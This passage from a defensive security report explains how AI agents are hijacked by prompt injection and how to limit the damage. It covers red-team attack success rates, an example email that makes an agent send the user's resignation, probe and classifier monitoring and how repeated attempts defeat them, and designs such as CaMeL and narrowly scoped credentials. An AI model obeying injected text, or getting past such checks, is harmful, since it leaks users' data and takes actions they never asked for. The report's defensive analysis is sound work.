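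Large numbers help GitGuardian sell its products. The public files also contain only what people exposed by mistake, while an agent on a developer's computer can read private files too. GitGuardian's data from Shai-Hulud 2, a software supply-chain attack that stole credentials, gives a better idea of what such machines hold. Of 6,943 compromised machines, 44 percent held more than 10 secrets and 5 percent held more than 100. Build machines, which also run workflows such as Cline's issue sorter, made up 59 percent of the total. The compromised machines may not be typical, because the attackers chose their targets.

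Of the exposed secrets that GitGuardian found to be valid in 2022, 64 percent still worked in January 2026. According to GitGuardian, teams leave secrets in place because replacing them might interrupt a running service.

Secrets differ in what they let a thief do, which a simple count does not show. About a third of the working secrets in MCP configuration files are keys for three web search and data collection services. Someone who steals one of these can mostly run up charges or use up the owner's quota. Another 14 percent are login details for PostgreSQL databases, which may let a thief change or delete every record, depending on the account's permissions.

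## What limits the damage when an agent is hijacked

A team can make its agent harder to hijack or limit what a hijacked agent can do. There is more published evidence on hijacking than on limiting the damage, because AI companies now report how often attacks succeed against their models. Those rates depend heavily on who is attacking.

### Models that resist injection

AI companies make models more resistant to prompt injection by attacking them and training them on the failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Another language model proposes an attack, receives the reasoning and actions of a simulated copy of the agent, and revises the attack. One attack found this way was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing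 the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI built a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13 percent. About 3.8 percent of the stronger injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's results.

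Success rates also depend on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

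In September 2026 Anthropic published results from testing Claude Fable 5.1 against a fixed set of attacks and against an attacker trained for the test. The fixed set, from the security company Gray Swan, contained 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8 percent chance against Claude Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2 percent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

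The trained attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, did far better. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and allowed 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking turned on. Probes are detectors that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Older Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
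|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even with probes on, Gray Swan's improved version of the Shade attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of the 40 against Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had looked quite safe against the earlier version.

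Anthropic calls this a stress test because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and could be caught if they try repeatedly. That reasoning is reasonable for a company's private systems but weaker for public projects, whose workflow files anyone can read. An attacker can copy such a project and practice on the copy, as Khan did with Cline's repository.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the stronger test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity misuse passes suspicious requests to that model. It passed on about 64 percent of requests, and by these figures roughly nine in ten of those ended in a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so the results are not a clean comparison of the two models,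 but they show that a safeguard against misuse can weaken protection against injection. Opus 4.8 had failed only 1.5 percent of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which used published techniques.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an independent test that includes newer models from several companies, gives agents long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones its researchers had found in practice. With five attempts per test case, the attack success rate was 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4 percent. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are about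 four percentage points, so the test does not show which of those two is more resistant.

Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of 10.0 percent on PromptArmor's benchmark, about twice its rate in Gray Swan's fixed test, although the attacker had a third as many attempts. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark as the hardest on leading models, but other fixed tests may be too easy.

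Better resistance lets the agent keep all its tools, which is a large advantage over other defenses. Security work is the most likely to suffer, since a report about an attack can look a lot like an attack. In Gray Swan's fixed test, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to the older model. A team that relies on resistance alone also has to accept whatever damage a successful attack causes.

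### Asking a person first

Approval prompts let a person stop an injected action after the model has proposed it, but only if the program shows the prompt before running the action. In bulletin AWS-2025-019, AWS responded to reports, mostly from the blog Embrace The Red, about its coding tools running commands without confirmation.

Amazon Q Developer used to run some harmless-looking commands without asking for confirmation. Attackers could plant instructions that ran their code through commands for searching files or printing text. Commands for checking network connections could leak data through the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. AWS began requiring confirmation for the search and text commands on July 17, 2025, and for the network commands on July 29. On August 1 it fixed a related flaw in its code editor, Kiro, but Kiro requires the new confirmation only in Supervised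 mode.

These fixes closed real gaps but also gave developers more prompts to answer. Coding agents search files constantly. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in a working year is malicious, its user will approve roughly 25,000 harmless requests that year and learn that approving is safe. Meta also lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a sound design can fail.

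People are best at catching actions that plainly don't belong to the task. They are much worse at catching a command that looks like the fix they asked for, as in the Sentry demonstration, or anything the dialog leaves out, as happened with Cursor's dialog.

It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for approval rarely, only before actions with serious consequences, and to show exactly what will happen. The Atlas agent asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI advises users to check the action and the information it would share. A maintainer who approves one release a week can compare it with the previous one. Asking for approval disrupts releases very little, but it seriously disrupts overnight jobs because the agent stops at the first question and waits until morning.

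Anthropic has moved toward automated approval with auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. In a test with 110 browsing scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in this mode, while 2.64 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode.

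A classifier does not tire, but an attacker can test it thousands of times. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each misses one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred, but mistakes are often related. In the stronger Shade test, probes cut the attack success rate by more than three quarters against Fable 5.1 but by only about a fifth against Sonnet 5. Perhaps the attacks that can fool a resistant model also look the most ordinary to a detector.

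### Limits on combined powers

Meta's Agents Rule of Two assumes that some injections will work. Until models can reliably detect and refuse them, Meta says, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

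One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change production systems. Meta would therefore restrict what it reads, using a filter that admits only text from trusted authors. People could review anything the filter wrongly blocked. An agent can also change its combination of powers partway through a session. It might first research a problem on the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

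Meta offers hypothetical examples and no experiments, but its reasoning fits the public GitHub and Supabase demonstrations. The agents in both had all three powers, and removing any one power would have stopped the leak.

The main objection is that many useful agents need all three. A support assistant has to read customers' messages, look up their accounts and reply. An agent that fixes crashes has to read error reports and run code on a machine that often holds credentials. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the rule, including background jobs where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise such agents, but safety would then depend again on how well a model resists attack.

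Teams can also misjudge which powers an agent has, since few people would consider a build cache like Cline's a sensitive system. A filter based on authorship can similarly misclassify text, because an employee may paste a customer's message into an internal document, where it appears to come from a trusted colleague.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that prevents outside text from choosing an agent's actions. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

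Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest complaint and email its order number to the warehouse. One model sees only this request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that fetches the complaint, extracts the order number and sends it to the warehouse's address. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the complaint and returns the number. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

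A malicious complaint can still supply a false order number, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the model that wrote the program never received the complaint. The labels on the data are a form of the capabilities that Hardy proposed to solve the confused deputy problem. They let the interpreter stop a private file from going to someone who has no right to read it, even when the planned action is an ordinary email.

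The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a fairly small loss for protection that does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. Running two models also costs more, and somebody has to write the policies. If the policies are too strict, the system often has to ask the user for permission, which brings back approval fatigue.

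A person could plan most of AgentDojo's tasks in advance. In debugging, however, the result of one test determines what to try next, and a program written beforehand cannot anticipate every result. CaMeL would therefore probably lower a coding agent's success rate by more than seven percentage points. It also cannot verify whether a statement is true, so an email that falsely reports an approval could still trigger a planned refund.

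### A read-only agent and a separate writer

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, use a simpler separation. A read-only agent proposes actions, and a separate job checks them and carries them out. Maintainers specify which kinds of action the job accepts and how many of each, and they can list which labels it may apply.

This works very well for an issue sorter. If the second job accepts one label per issue from a list of three, a stranger who takes complete control of the agent can only get an issue mislabeled. The check is reliable because the program only has to compare a word with a list.

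Free text is much harder to check. A rule about where data may go can stop a leak like GitLost, but no simple rule can detect a misleading paragraph or a subtle flaw in a code change. For code, the separate step usually has to include automated tests and a human reviewer. The reviewer becomes the weak point if agents submit more changes than anyone can read carefully.

The second job also needs protection from files the agent may have altered, such as those in Cline's shared cache.

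This arrangement is least suited to tasks that require an agent to act, observe the effect and adjust. An agent that tunes a server's settings, for example, has to see whether each change helped before choosing the next. The work slows down if every change has to wait for a separate job, and it may not be worth automating if a person has to approve each one.

### Credentials that expire or stay out of reach

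A broad credential can still do harm under any of these designs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

The most direct remedy is to narrow the scope of the agent's credentials. A token for one repository cannot expose the others, even if an outsider fully controls the agent. OpenAI similarly advises users of browser agents to stay logged out when the task doesn't need an account, or to log in only to the sites it requires. Narrow scopes hamper exploratory work most. A developer tracing a fault through several services may not know which ones the agent will need, and is likely to grant access to all of them to avoid repeated interruptions.

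Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. If Cline's stolen npm token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless long before the unauthorized release. Long unattended jobs need a way to renew their credentials, which takes some work to set up, but short lifetimes cause little trouble for most other tasks.

Expiry limits the damage far less when the attacker acts through the agent. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the leak happened during one conversation, while the token was valid and the agent was supposed to be using it. An agent in a workflow also gets a new credential for each run. If opening an issue starts the workflow, an outsider whose first attempt fails can open another and try again on an agent with a new credential.

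Another option is to keep the key outside the agent's environment, so that a hijacked agent cannot print it. The agent sends its request to a small program called a proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request to the service. GitHub's Agentic Workflows do this by keeping the keys for the language model and MCP servers in separate containers.

A proxy prevents the key from being copied, but the agent can still request anything the key allows, so the proxy needs rules limiting which services it contacts and which actions it forwards. Using a proxy is awkward for developers whose command-line tools expect keys on the same computer. It also does not stop a tool like postmark-mcp from stealing the data it is given.

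### The case for write rights

For routine changes, giving an agent narrow write access may be safer than keeping it read-only. If an agent can only suggest changes, someone else has to apply them. That person would want to read a difficult change anyway, but with hundreds of routine updates to third-party components, the copying and checking may take more time than the agent saves. People who approve changes in bulk tend to stop reading them, and they apply them with their own credentials, which are often much broader than the agent would need.

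The best candidates for actions an agent can take without separate approval are changes that are easy to undo and that nobody relies on until a later check. For instance, an agent can usually commit to a separate branch of a project, as long as no workflow with access to secrets automatically runs the code in that branch. Deleting backups, changing who has access and publishing to users are poor candidates. An agent rarely needs to do any of these in the middle of a task, so requiring separate approval causes little delay.

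Some harmful delays can also be avoided only by letting an agent act alone. Cline's unauthorized release stayed available for almost eight hours after StepSecurity's system flagged it. An agent allowed to withdraw releases but not publish them could have taken it down while the maintainers were asleep. An outsider who hijacked that agent could withdraw a good version and break other people's builds for a morning, but could not put code on their machines.
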